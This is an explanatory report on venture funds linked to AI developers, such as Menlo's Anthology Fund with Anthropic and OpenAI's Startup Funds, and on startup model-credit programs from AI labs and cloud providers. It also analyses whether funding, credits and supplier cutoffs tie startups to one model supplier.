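# The Anthology Fund, the OpenAI Startup Fund and other venture funds and credit programs linked to AI developers

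## Who finances and controls the funds, and what startups receive

The Anthology Fund is a $100 million venture fund for AI startups. Menlo Ventures, a Silicon Valley investment firm, supplied the money and launched the fund in July 2024 in partnership with Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has had a fund under its own name since 2021, with money from outside investors. News of a second fund came in August 2026, and OpenAI reportedly finances that one itself. Both companies are AI developers, meaning they train large general-purpose models and sell access to them. Many startups buy that access to build their own products. A lab-linked fund is one that a developer finances, controls, or lends its name and staff to. It gives the developer a relationship with these customers while they are still small.

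### How a venture fund works

A venture fund is usually a partnership. Its limited partners (pension funds, universities, wealthy families, sometimes companies) supply nearly all the money but do not choose the investments. The general partner, a person or a firm, chooses them and collects an annual fee plus a share of any profit, by custom about a fifth. The fund buys equity (shares) in startups. If it invests $1 million in a startup worth $10 million including the new money, it owns a tenth of the company. It then holds the shares, often for years, until an exit, when the startup is sold to another company or listed on a stock exchange. Startups raise money in rounds, from pre-seed and seed through Series A, Series B and so on. Each round has a lead investor, who negotiates the price and usually invests the most. An investor who returns in a later round makes a follow-on investment.

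When a general partner wants to invest more in one company than the fund can spare, it can set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate legal entity that pools investors' money, usually for a single investment. Menlo and OpenAI's first fund have both relied heavily on SPVs.

In corporate venture capital, an operating company invests in startups partly for the return and partly for strategic benefit, such as an early look at new technology or a better chance of winning a customer. Google and Nvidia both invest in AI startups this way. The money is usually the corporation's own, which is not the case for the Anthology Fund or OpenAI's first fund.

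### The Anthology Fund

When the Anthology Fund launched, Anthropic called it an initiative "financed by Menlo". Menlo provides the money to buy shares, and its partners make up the investment team. Anthropic contributes its name, free use of its models and staff time. Menlo Ventures' launch page, *Powering AI Innovation*, describes six Menlo partners working closely with Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Mike Krieger, its chief product officer at the time, but does not mention Anthropic having a vote on investments. Neither launch statement specifies whether Anthology is a separate partnership or a name for investments from Menlo's main funds, which makes some of the later figures hard to interpret.

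Investments start at $100,000. According to the launch page, funding is available "from seed to expansion stages", but the page's FAQ lists only pre-seed, seed and Series A rounds. Menlo either leads or joins these rounds. It negotiates terms case by case, so there is no standard equity stake like those startup accelerators take. When Menlo leads a round, it expects to stay involved for seven to ten years, and it hopes to make follow-on investments in the most promising companies.

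The fund lists five areas of interest: AI infrastructure, new applications in fields such as medicine and law, consumer products, trust and safety tools, and software with broad social benefits, for instance in education or job creation. These areas probably cover almost any AI startup, and Menlo says it will also consider exceptional ideas in any sector.

Along with the money, a startup received $25,000 in API credits, which are free allowances for calling Claude from its own software. It also got developer support from Anthropic, quarterly technical sessions, demo days twice a year, credits from Menlo's infrastructure partners and part-time desk space in Menlo's offices. The package had grown a year later, when Menlo Ventures' *Q2 2025 Update from the Anthology Fund* (2025) listed $30,000 in Anthropic credits and $100,000 in credits for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Together these exceed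 the smallest cheque the fund writes. Startups outside the fund can get credits too, but they cannot easily get access to Anthropic's staff. Das's *Q3 2025 Anthology Fund Update* (2025) names Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Boris Cherny, who created the programming tool Claude Code, among the speakers at a founders' afternoon in September 2025. Tim Tully, a Menlo partner, said in an article that CryptoRank carries that founders want access "to the models, to the engineers, to the executive team".

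Founders do not have to build on Claude, as Menlo Ventures stated on its launch page. Menlo did assume that the best developers would want to use Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it called the best language model in the world as of June 2024. By August 2025 it had attached a looser condition, "some key alignment with Anthropic". This condition cannot be very strict, because the portfolio includes OpenRouter, which offers a single interface to many developers' models. Menlo had also named three types of investment: first cheques for talented founders, lead or smaller supporting cheques at seed and Series A, and supporting investments in companies of "strategic benefit to Anthropic". The size of Menlo's stake in Anthropic helps explain why it would use its own money for the third type.

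### Growth, exits and the $250 million

Menlo counted more than 30 companies in the portfolio in August 2025 and, as Das reported, more than 45 that October, with twelve added in the third quarter. Menlo Ventures' *Menlo Turns 50 and Announces $3B in Fresh Capital* (2026) puts the number above 60 in June 2026, with three exits. Microsoft bought Fintool, which makes software for financial analysis. Cursor, a company in the portfolio of OpenAI's first fund, bought Graphite, a tool for programmers. Cisco announced in May that it intended to buy Astrix Security, and that deal was still pending in June. Menlo gives no price for any of the three deals.

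Das also writes that Anthology companies raise later funding rounds at nearly two to three times the rate of other companies. The update does not identify those other companies or give the counts behind the ratio. A more basic problem is that Menlo usually aims to lead the next round of a company in which it first made a small investment, so its own investments can raise the rate. Even if the claim is true, it may be weak evidence of what outside investors think of the portfolio.

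The amount the fund has invested is less clear. The Cryptonomist (2026) reported on 23 June 2026 that the fund had invested about $250 million in more than 60 companies. The Next Web's *Menlo Ventures raises $3bn on the back of one Anthropic bet* (2026) repeated the figure the next day without giving a source. Menlo's own announcement of 23 June gives the company count and the exits but no dollar amount. The origin of the figure is therefore uncertain, and neither article explains whether it includes follow-on investments from Menlo's larger funds.

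A $100 million fund cannot invest $250 million unless Menlo enlarged it, recycled money from exits, or counted investments from its other funds. Spread over 60 companies, $250 million averages about $4.2 million each, compared with $1.7 million for the original $100 million. The higher average would fit a portfolio in which Menlo leads a fair number of rounds. But the total looks too small to cover everything Menlo has put into these companies. The Next Web reports that over the previous year Menlo invested $100 million in Wispr, an Anthology company that makes the dictation product Wispr Flow. Counting that investment would leave $150 million for all the other companies, including Goodfire and OpenRouter, where Menlo had also led rounds or added to its stake. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the total covers first investments and some follow-ons.

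The Next Web's article also gives $250 million as the amount that Menlo's main fund and its insiders put into Anthropic's Series D round in 2024. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have confused the two figures. Until Menlo publishes a total, it is unclear what the press figure of "about $250 million" covers.

Nobody outside Menlo and its investors knows whether the Anthology Fund makes money. Renbarger (2026), in *Menlo Ventures Sees IRR of 40%+ on Recent Funds*, used leaked performance data on Menlo's early-stage and growth funds since 2012 but could not learn the Anthology Fund's returns. The fund's three exits don't show its returns either, because their prices are unknown.

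### OpenAI's first fund and Sam Altman's ownership of it

OpenAI announced its Startup Fund in May 2021 at Microsoft's developer conference. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches $100M AI Startup Fund to Propel New Ideas in AI* (2021) gives the initial size as $100 million, with money from Microsoft and other partners. Commitments later reached $175 million. The fund states on its website that "OpenAI itself is not an investor". As with the Anthology Fund, the developer contributes its name and expertise, while others bear any losses.

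In February 2024, Axios' *Sam Altman owns OpenAI's venture capital fund* (2024) reported from federal securities filings that the fund's legal owner was Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and not OpenAI or its nonprofit parent. Axios noted that outside limited partners are unusual in a corporate fund, though other companies have had them. This fund differed from other corporate funds because the company's chief executive owned it personally.

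An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had wanted to start quickly, that putting the fund in Altman's name was the easiest way to do so given OpenAI's structure, and that the arrangement was always meant to be temporary. It was still in place in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him within days. If the dismissal had stood, a former employee would have controlled a fund that bore OpenAI's name and held Microsoft's money. Axios asked whether any contract would have prevented that and got no answer.

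The transfer came soon after, around the start of April 2024. New filings removed Altman as general partner and put Ian Hathaway, a partner in the fund since 2021, in control. OpenAI said in a statement, which Quartz reprints, that Altman had not personally invested in the fund and had no financial interest in it. If so, his position mattered mainly because the general partner decides which startups get the money, an authority that did not legally belong to OpenAI for more than two years. Hathaway had run the fund's accelerator program, and Dataconomy's *OpenAI benched Sam Altman again* (2024) also describes him as a co-founder of the investment firm Far Out Ventures. The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund* credits him with the investments in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, and Cursor, a coding tool. At the time of the transfer, the fund reported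 gross assets of more than $325 million.

The fund also raised money through special purpose vehicles (SPVs), in which an investor typically backs one known company instead of relying on the general partner to choose a whole portfolio. It raised $10 million for one SPV in February 2024 and $15 million for the next that April, the latter from two investors whose identities were unknown, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund Raises $15M* (2024). The fifth and largest brought in over $44 million, according to *OpenAI Startup Fund raises $44M in its largest SPV yet*. *OpenAI’s startup empire* puts all five at $114 million, on top of the $175 million main fund. SPVs therefore supplied about 40% of the combined total.

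Startups in the fund do not have to use OpenAI's models, according to a profile by F4 Fund, another investment firm. The benefits they receive besides money are less well documented than Anthology's. When the fund had made at least 16 investments, Kate Clark wrote in The Information that OpenAI was offering perks and early access to win deals, and that this strategy could tie young companies to its models and to Microsoft's cloud.

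### A second fund with OpenAI's own money

In August 2026, OpenAI was reported to have a second fund, worth $400 million. According to *OpenAI Startup Fund*, an entry in Everything Startups' investor directory, the fund is more than twice the size of its predecessor, OpenAI is reportedly the only investor, and the company was looking for an experienced venture capitalist to lead it. This secondhand summary is thin sourcing for a change of some importance. If the report is right, OpenAI has moved from lending its name to a fund to practising ordinary corporate venture capital, with its own money at risk.

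In an earlier article for The Information, Clark reported that OpenAI was already looking for a seasoned investor to lead a successor fund far larger than the first, and that its representatives were telling venture investors it would soon start raising the money. OpenAI's plan evidently changed later from raising the money to supplying it. Clark expected recruitment to be hard because partners at established firms rarely leave before their existing funds pay out, which can take years.

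F4 Fund lists Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's former chief operating officer, and Hathaway as leaders of the first fund. *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Lightcap announced on 11 August 2026 that he was leaving OpenAI after eight years to "start something new". The article does not connect his departure with either fund. The directory entry still lists Hathaway as a partner.

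| Vehicle | Source of money | Control | Equity taken | Model requirement | Benefits besides money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthology Fund (2024) | Menlo Ventures | Menlo's partners | Yes, from $100,000, on terms that Menlo negotiates case by case | None, but "some key alignment" with Anthropic | $30,000 in Claude credits, $100,000 in AWS credits, events with Anthropic staff, help from Menlo |
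| OpenAI Startup Fund (2021) | Microsoft and other outside investors | Sam Altman until 2024, then Ian Hathaway | Yes, mostly in early-stage companies | None, according to F4 Fund | Perks and early access, according to The Information |
| OpenAI's second fund (2026) | OpenAI alone, reportedly | OpenAI was seeking a leader in August 2026 | Terms not public | Not public | Not public |

### Who gains

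Menlo has more at stake in Anthropic itself than in the Anthology Fund. It first invested in Anthropic in 2023, when the company had no product or revenue, and led its $750 million Series D a year later. About $500 million of that round came through an SPV. Menlo has invested roughly $1 billion in Anthropic in total, through that SPV and four of its regular funds. The stake was worth about $14 billion in June 2026. In November, around the time of Anthropic's stock market listing, *Menlo-Anteil an Anthropic ist laut Reuters 20 Mrd. Dollar wert* (Seyfferth, 2026) cited a Reuters estimate that Menlo held about 1.5 percent of the company, worth more than $20 billion.

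The Anthology Fund is small compared with Menlo's stake in Anthropic. Even if the fund has spent the reported $250 million, the stake was worth 56 times as much in June and at least 80 times as much in November.

Most of Menlo's return on the fund has to come from its shares in the startups, as in any other venture fund, so it has a financial reason to care whether they succeed. Menlo also gains if the startups make Anthropic more valuable, but it owns only about 1.5 percent of Anthropic. To recover $250 million through that stake alone, the sixty-odd startups would have to add almost $17 billion to Anthropic's value.

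The fund more likely benefits Menlo by giving it early access to founders and companies. Menlo Ventures describes the portfolio as "a real-time window" into talent and new companies, and The Next Web compares it to an early-warning system that shows which applications are becoming popular. Small first investments give Menlo a reason to be involved when a company like Wispr is ready to raise $100 million. The association with Anthropic helps to attract founders, and the Anthropic stake helped Menlo raise $3 billion in new funds in June 2026. Most of the profit on that stake belongs to the limited partners and the investors in the SPV. If Menlo's partners receive the customary fifth, their share of a $13 billion gain would still be about $2.6 billion, ten times what the Anthology Fund has reportedly deployed.

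The arrangement costs Anthropic little. At $25,000 to $30,000 a company, credits for 60 startups are worth $1.5 million to $1.8 million at list price, and Anthropic also contributes staff time. In return, it meets a steady supply of founders, some of whom will become paying customers. It risks no capital on the startups, but has no announced claim on the profit if one becomes very valuable. OpenAI was in the same position with its first fund, whose gains on Cursor and Harvey belong to Microsoft and the other outside investors. As sole investor in the $400 million fund, OpenAI would keep most of the profit on the next such company and bear the losses on the rest.

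## Free model credits and the competition for startup customers

Credits reach far more startups than AI developers' own venture funds. The Anthology Fund had backed about 60 companies by June 2026, while Amazon's AWS counts more than 330,000 startups in its support program, Activate.

### How credits work

A credit is a balance on a startup's account with a supplier. When the startup's software calls a model, the supplier deducts the price from that balance instead of billing the startup. Developers charge for their models by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. AWS applies credits to each month's eligible charges before asking for cash. The startup cannot choose which charges the credits cover, and the credits usually expire within one or two years.

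Credits usually cost the supplier less than their face value. The supplier gives up some computing capacity, plus whatever the startup would have paid without the credits. Twimbit's *OpenAI is now funding startups with a currency it prints itself* cites reports that OpenAI's compute margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, reached roughly 70% by October 2025. OpenAI has never confirmed the figure. If the figure is right and OpenAI has spare capacity, $500,000 in credits costs it about $150,000 to honour. When demand exceeds supply, free tokens displace paid ones and the real cost approaches the list price.

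An equity investor takes a share of the startup in exchange for cash, which the startup can spend on salaries, rent or a rival AI developer's models. A supplier that gives only credits gets no share, so it profits only if the startup keeps using its models and starts paying for them.

In May 2026 OpenAI tried a mixture of the two when Altman offered every startup in the current class at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator, $2 million in tokens in exchange for equity. The class had about 169 companies, and the share each would give up depended on its value at its first priced round, according to *Sam Altman makes ‘mic drop’ offer to every Y Combinator startup* (2026). Konduparty describes the contract as an uncapped SAFE, or simple agreement for future equity, which turns into shares at a later round and sets no ceiling on the valuation. OpenAI would get about 10% of a startup that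 investors valued at $20 million, or about 2% of one they valued at $100 million. At a 70% margin, OpenAI would spend about $600,000 on computing for shares that would cost a cash investor $2 million.

At about the same time, Anthropic raised its offer to Y Combinator startups from $30,000 in credits to $500,000 and asked for no equity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic are giving away millions in computing power*, OpenAI soon matched that offer and made the equity part optional, letting startups take another $1.5 million in credits in exchange for shares.

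### What each program offers

Startups outside Y Combinator get much less from Anthropic directly. In early October 2026, Anthropic expanded its Claude Startups program with a free year of Claude Team, its paid plan for groups, and $1,000 in credits (Hale, 2026, *Anthropic is offering startups a free year of Claude Team*). Companies qualified if they were under five years old or had raised money in the past two years (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic надає стартапам безкоштовний рік членства в Claude Team*). The program was full by 30 October, and Anthropic also turned away applicants whose forms it was still reviewing. It attributes the closure to far more interest than it had expected.

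Anthropic's *Claude Startups* page advertises "up to $45,000" in discounts and credits from other companies that build with Claude. Members also get group sessions with Anthropic's engineers every other week. Startups can get up to $100,000 in Claude credits through a venture capital firm in Anthropic's VC Partner Program. Anthropic invites firms to join if they invest in AI startups that already use Claude or want to. It publishes no expiry date for the credits. A startup backed by a partner firm could therefore get more than three times the $30,000 in Claude credits that Menlo listed for Anthology companies in 2025. Some partners outside venture capital also distribute credits. Amii, a Canadian AI institute, offers up to $30,000 through its *Claude for Startups Program*.

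OpenAI's terms are harder to establish. *OpenAI for Startups*, an entry in an independent directory of startup offers, states that OpenAI had stopped offering startup credits by September 2026, including those arranged through investors. The entry is probably right that OpenAI has no public application with a published amount. But in July OpenAI was still inviting venture firms to apply for credits and higher usage limits for their portfolios, and the offers to Y Combinator companies were only weeks old. Balderton, a European venture firm, lists up to $50,000 in OpenAI credits for companies up to Series A. Most likely, OpenAI gives credits through chosen investors and accelerators, on terms it does not publish.

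OpenAI also runs Grove, a five-week program for about 15 people who may not yet have an idea for a company. OpenAI (2026) offered them mentoring and early access to new tools, and closed applications on 12 January. Participants receive $50,000 in credits, according to an OpenAI summary reproduced in PulseAugur's *OpenAI launches Grove program to support early-stage AI company builders*. Gend's *Join OpenAI Grove for early‑stage company growth* notes that they do not have to build on OpenAI's models.

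The cloud companies publish more detail. AWS's *Apply for Activate Credits* lists up to $5,000 in credits for self-funded founders and up to $200,000 for startups that come through an investor or accelerator in its network. Startups must be less than ten years old and must not have raised a Series B. Other AWS pages list different amounts, with $1,000 for self-funded startups and a maximum of $100,000.

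Google Cloud's *Our AI program is built to accelerate AI Startups* describes a program that offers up to $350,000 in credits over two years to venture-funded companies less than five years old. The companies must use, or plan to use, Google's Gemini models as a foundation of their main product. Credits cover the whole bill in the first year, up to $250,000, but appear to cover only 20% of it in the second, up to $100,000. A startup would therefore have to run up $500,000 in second-year charges, and pay $400,000 of that itself, to collect the full $100,000.

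Microsoft gives startups up to $5,000 in credits once it has verified their business, and up to $150,000 in total as they use more of Azure, its cloud service. When the credits run out, Microsoft automatically moves the account to standard pricing. Its earlier terms required startups without a partner investor to spend their credits within 90 days of signing up, but it states no time limit for the new program.

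| Program | Maximum credits | Main conditions | Expiry | Pays for Claude? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Startups | $1,000 at the October launch; up to $100,000 more through an investor | Closed to new applicants, but the investor route remains | Not published | Yes, on Anthropic's own API |
| OpenAI, through investors | Not published; Balderton lists $50,000 | A partner investor | Not published | No |
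| AWS Activate | $5,000 self-funded; $200,000 through a partner | Under ten years old, before Series B | Usually one to two years | Yes, on AWS |
| Google for Startups | $350,000 for AI startups | Under five years old, venture funding, product built on Gemini | Two years | No, apart from a separate $10,000 |
| Microsoft for Startups | $150,000 | Amount grows with use of Azure | Not stated | No |

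### Which credits pay for Claude

AWS, Microsoft and Google all sell access to Claude, but only AWS lets startups pay for it with their main credits. *Claude startup credits while the cohort is full*, a guide for founders, reports this, and the companies' terms confirm it. AWS lets startups spend credits on other developers' models, which it sells through Bedrock. Microsoft lists Anthropic among the providers its credits do not cover, though they do cover OpenAI models that Azure sells directly. Google's program credits exclude all third-party models, but its 2025 document *Startup Perks* lists a separate $10,000 for some members to spend on models from Anthropic and two other developers.

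Anthropic's credits work only on its own API, not through any cloud company. A founder can't pool them with AWS credits, but can use up one balance and then the other without changing models.

Credits can matter more to a founder than the list price. Suppose a startup expects to spend $10,000 a month on models and thinks Claude is slightly better than Gemini for its product. With AWS credits, its servers and Claude use are both free for a while. With Google credits, Gemini is free but Claude costs $10,000 a month from the start, so Claude would have to be much better to be worth it. Christopher Acker, whose company SuperPenguin tracks AI spending, would always take whichever model had free credits. Acker told The Wall Street Journal that this would mean choosing an expensive Anthropic model covered by credits over a cheap Chinese model.

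### How long credits last

A hypothetical startup that spends $10,000 a month on models would use up the $1,000 in credits from Claude Startups in three days, $25,000 in two and a half months, and $100,000 in ten months. Credits worth $500,000 would last more than four years, so the startup would lose over half of them if they expired after two years.

Few startups hope to keep their usage flat, however. If spending starts at $10,000 a month and grows by 20% a month, $25,000 in credits lasts a little over two months and $100,000 lasts about six. When the larger grant runs out, the startup is using about $30,000 worth of tokens a month and has to start paying for them, switch to something cheaper or find more credits. The larger grant is four times the size of the smaller one but lasts less than three times as long, and it leaves the supplier with a much larger potential customer.

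### Help for founders, or a contest for customers

Sponsors present credits as help for companies with little cash. AWS argued in 2024 that experiments can be expensive for a small startup team, and said it had provided more than $6 billion in credits. Anthropic said in October 2026 that most people will get the benefits of AI through companies that build on models, and that working with founders is therefore central to its mission. It had been blunter in May, when its *Claude for Startups* page told founders to "Token max to product market fit on us", meaning that they could use as many tokens as they liked, at Anthropic's expense, until they had a product that people wanted.

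Hans Ibarra, who is building a voice AI startup called Dialogus, told The Wall Street Journal that a founder without offers of free credits has to raise money to buy the same computing power. Raising money usually means giving up shares. The Journal's July 2026 report (its opening is reprinted in OODA Loop's *AI Giants Are Handing Out Tons of Free Computing Power*) found that some founders could put off raising money, while others played suppliers off against one another. Some founders had offers from several companies that together exceeded $3 million, about the size of a median American seed round.

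The Journal nonetheless described the offers as a contest for lasting revenue. According to *美AI巨头为抢客户大打价格战* (2026), a summary by the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技, the AI companies want to sign up startups early so that their tools become indispensable as the startups grow. The report estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic might give Y Combinator companies up to $800 million in credits over the next year. That assumes four classes of 200 startups, with each startup taking $500,000 from each developer. The figure is a maximum at list price, and the actual computing cost could be far lower.

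AI developers also offer inducements other than credits. The same report cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a heavy user of Anthropic's $200-a-month plan can consume $8,000 worth of tokens, and a user of OpenAI's equivalent plan $14,000. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that in May, OpenAI gave new business customers two free months of its programming tool Codex, just as Anthropic was angering some subscribers with new limits.

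The terms of the programs fit the Journal's account better than the sponsors'. The largest grants go to startups that already have investors, which would be unlikely if the main aim were to help founders short of cash. AWS offers those startups up to 40 times as much as it offers self-funded founders. Microsoft releases more credits as a startup uses more of Azure, and Google asks for a commitment to Gemini. Even when AWS pays for startups to use rivals' models, it has a commercial reason. Hu reported in *Amazon offers free credits for startups to use AI models including Anthropic* that AWS wanted a larger market share for Bedrock, where it can gain a customer whichever model the startup picks. Grove is the clearest exception, but it has only about 15 people in a cohort.

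None of these companies has published the share of credit recipients who go on to pay, and the Journal's reporting does not include it. Anthropic named Cursor, Replit and Perplexity among its leading startup users in 2025, but did not say whether they had started on credits. Even if a high share of recipients went on to pay, that would not by itself show that credits win customers, because many of them would have bought access to a leading model anyway. A useful test would compare recipients with similar startups that got no credits, about a year after the free use ended.

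How quickly a supplier recovers the cost of its credits depends heavily on the missing number, the share of startups that stay. Suppose, again for illustration, that a supplier gives ten startups $500,000 each in credits, at a real cost of $150,000 per startup, and that each startup that stays spends $30,000 a month at a 70% margin. If five stay, the supplier recovers its $1.5 million in a little over a year. If only one stays, recovery takes about six years, unless that startup becomes a very large customer.

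## Whether funding and credits tie startups to one supplier

A startup is locked in to a supplier when it would lose more by leaving than it would gain from a better or cheaper rival. Sales figures cannot show lock-in, because satisfied customers also keep paying.

### How a startup could become tied

Startups adapt their products to the quirks of a particular model. They revise their prompts, the standing instructions that the model receives with each request, until the answers are good enough. They also build tests around those answers and connect the model to tools such as a search engine or a customer database. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so a team that changes supplier has to repeat much of this work.

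Switching suppliers is harder if the developer also hosts the product. Through its Claude Managed Agents service, Anthropic runs agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) on its infrastructure. Product Impact Pod's *Anthropic Is No Longer a Model Company* argues that a company cannot easily move such an agent to another model, because Anthropic holds the agent's tools, stored state and operating history. This is one commentator's opinion, but the mechanism is plausible.

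Startups receive credits while they are making these early choices. A founder with $100,000 in Claude credits has little reason to pay to test other models, and may not learn until the credits run out that a cheaper model would have been good enough.

Founders may also hesitate to drop a supplier when their investor has a stake in it. Menlo's interests are mixed because it invests in both Anthropic and startups that might use Claude. Suppose a startup moves $1 million a year of spending to Claude, and the stock market values Anthropic at 25 times its annual revenue. Anthropic's value rises by $25 million, and a 1.5% stake in it gains $375,000. Suppose also that the startup is worth $50 million and Menlo owns a tenth of it. If Claude is a poor choice and lowers the startup's value by 8%, Menlo loses $400,000. The gain and the loss are close enough that Menlo's shares in the startup do not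 rule out pressure to use Claude, though there is no public sign of any.

The sharpest complaints come from people who buy models or back companies that do. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* collects several. Quinn Slack, a longtime Anthropic customer who runs the coding startup Amp, warned that a single winner in the model race could "push around and stomp their customers". Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz expects developers to keep their most powerful models for themselves and sell everyone else smaller versions. Casado was on Cursor's board, so he had a stake in the matter. Dylan Field, the chief executive of the design software company Figma, said Anthropic was "not consistently candid". Anthropic had asked Figma to be a launch partner for Claude Design, then shortly before release added features that made Claude Design a direct competitor to Figma.

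All three object to depending on a supplier that also sells applications, though none was talking about the Anthology Fund. An investment could make that problem worse by giving the supplier an earlier look at a startup's plans.

### The sponsors' answer

The Anthology Fund does not require startups to use Anthropic's models. According to F4 Fund, OpenAI's first fund did not require startups to use OpenAI's models either. Tim Tully of Menlo told TechCrunch (2024) that the Anthology Fund was a way to find companies building "on Anthropic or AI more broadly". Menlo has a financial interest in being open, since a fund that turned away every founder who preferred another model would miss good investments.

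The sponsors also argue that startups build better products when they are close to a developer. Menlo Ventures promises founders a sense of "where the puck is headed in AI", which can save them work. For example, a startup that knows the next model will handle much longer documents can stop writing software to split them up. Menlo Ventures' *Inside Anthology Day* adds that founders collaborate with Anthropic to help shape future models. But a founder who explains what a model gets wrong usually has to explain what the product is for, so Anthropic can learn about a new market as well as how to improve Claude.

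A startup can reduce its dependence on one supplier by building its product to call models from several developers. OpenRouter, an Anthology Fund portfolio company, lets its customers switch models with a small edit, but they still have to revise their prompts and rerun their tests.

### When moving pays

A startup gains by changing supplier when:

(monthly saving + monthly value of better quality) × months the advantage lasts > one-off cost of moving

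A hypothetical startup spends $30,000 a month on Claude and could get similar results elsewhere for $24,000. Switching would take two engineers six weeks, at $20,000 a month each, plus $15,000 to run both models side by side during testing, for a total of $75,000. Because models change quickly, the founders expect the price advantage to last at most a year, which would save them no more than $72,000, less than the cost of switching.

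| Situation | Monthly gain | Gain over a year | Cost of moving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product tuned to one model | $6,000 | $72,000 | $75,000 | Stay |
| Same, but the rival's quality is worth $2,000 a month more | $8,000 | $96,000 | $75,000 | Move |
| Product built for several models | $6,000 | $72,000 | $10,000 | Move |
| Product tuned to one model, with ten times the usage | $60,000 | $720,000 | $200,000 | Move |

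Unused credits mostly affect when the startup switches. If it still has $100,000 in Claude credits, it can use Claude for free for a little over three months, so it should use them up before it moves. What its engineers build in the meantime has the lasting effect. If free tokens lead them to tune everything to Claude, the cost of moving rises from $10,000 to $75,000, which in this example is just enough to stop the startup from leaving.

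Credits from a rival make it easier to switch. An offer of $100,000 would cover about four months of the startup's usage at the rival's prices and save it roughly $125,000 in payments to Anthropic, which is more than the move would cost. Founders who collect offers from several suppliers, as some did in 2026, should therefore be fairly hard to tie to one. Credits seem more likely to tie a founder who has only one offer and no time to build for a second model.

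The last row of the table matters most to suppliers. A customer's savings from switching grow in proportion to its usage, but the cost of rewriting its product probably grows more slowly. If so, the large customers that suppliers most want to keep are the least tied to them.

### What customers have done

Independent survey data on how often companies switch model suppliers are hard to find. Menlo publishes research on the model market, but its stake in Anthropic gives it an interest in the results. Usage figures are more helpful, although they cover only some customers.

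The venture investor Tunguz (2026) tracked OpenRouter traffic for models from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Traffic reached nearly 6 trillion tokens a week in late 2025 but had fallen to 0.6 trillion by April 2026, as competitors released other models. Customers can evidently leave a developer within months when switching is easy. However, OpenRouter users are not typical customers, because they have already chosen a tool that makes switching simple.

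Menlo's investment in OpenRouter shows that Menlo does not insist on Claude, but the investment may still have been in Anthropic's interests. A developer with a leading model can gain when switching is easy, since much of the switching will be to its model. By Tunguz's count, Anthropic was processing more than 100 times xAI's volume on OpenRouter.

OpenAI's first fund offers a better test, because two of its best-known companies took on rival models. Cursor had Anthropic's Claude 4 from its release in 2025, according to Best of AI's *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models* (2025), and may have used rival models earlier. Harvey announced in May 2025 that it would add models from Anthropic and Google. Despite the fund's backing and early access, Cursor relied little on OpenAI by August 2026, when it said that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its users'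 traffic.

Tunguz points out that Cursor still relied on OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for its models while all three sold competing products, which squeezed its profit margins. A startup that uses several models can bargain with its suppliers by threatening to switch, but this doesn't help much if they all compete for its customers. Cursor got out of this position by joining another model developer, SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026 and completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August.

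### When the supplier is the one to leave

A startup cannot always choose when to change suppliers, though the switching condition assumes it can. In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, got less than a week's notice that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3.x models, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). (Cognition later bought Windsurf.) Windsurf said it had been willing to pay for the capacity. It removed direct access for free users, let customers connect their own Anthropic accounts, and offered Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at a reduced rate.

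Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes him as saying, "I think it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." Kaplan also cited a shortage of computing power and told TechCrunch that Anthropic wanted to favour customers who would work with it "sustainably", as Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) reports.

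The shortage was probably real. Nearly a year later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold growth and was seeing about 80-fold, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*. But OpenAI's expected purchase of Windsurf, rather than the shortage, explains why Windsurf lost capacity while Cursor got the newest Claude models at launch. The purchase never happened, and by 16 July all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4.

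Windsurf was a customer, and nothing suggests that the Anthology Fund had invested in it. But any Anthology company that relies on Claude could be in the same position if one of Anthropic's rivals tried to buy it. The risk would matter most at the exit, when founders and investors expect to be paid, because a buyer will offer less for a company that might lose its main supplier on the day of the sale.

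OpenAI did something similar to Cursor, which its own fund had backed. On 28 August 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models on 12 November. Its contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* argues that Musk's companies could not be trusted to follow its terms. It cites a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The statement does not mention the fund's investment.

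Anthropic said within hours that it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, Euronext reported. OpenAI let the November deadline pass and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the deal strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output. SpaceX had just renamed Cursor to Grok Build. The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold.

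Cursor had 76 days' notice and several other suppliers, and OpenAI's models handled a small part of its traffic. Windsurf had less than a week and lost models that its customers particularly wanted. OpenAI said it gave Cursor the maximum notice that their contract provided. For a founder worried about dependence, a long notice period may be worth more than another $50,000 in credits. Founders have little legal protection when a supplier drops them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's rules on changing cloud provider only protect customers who choose to leave.

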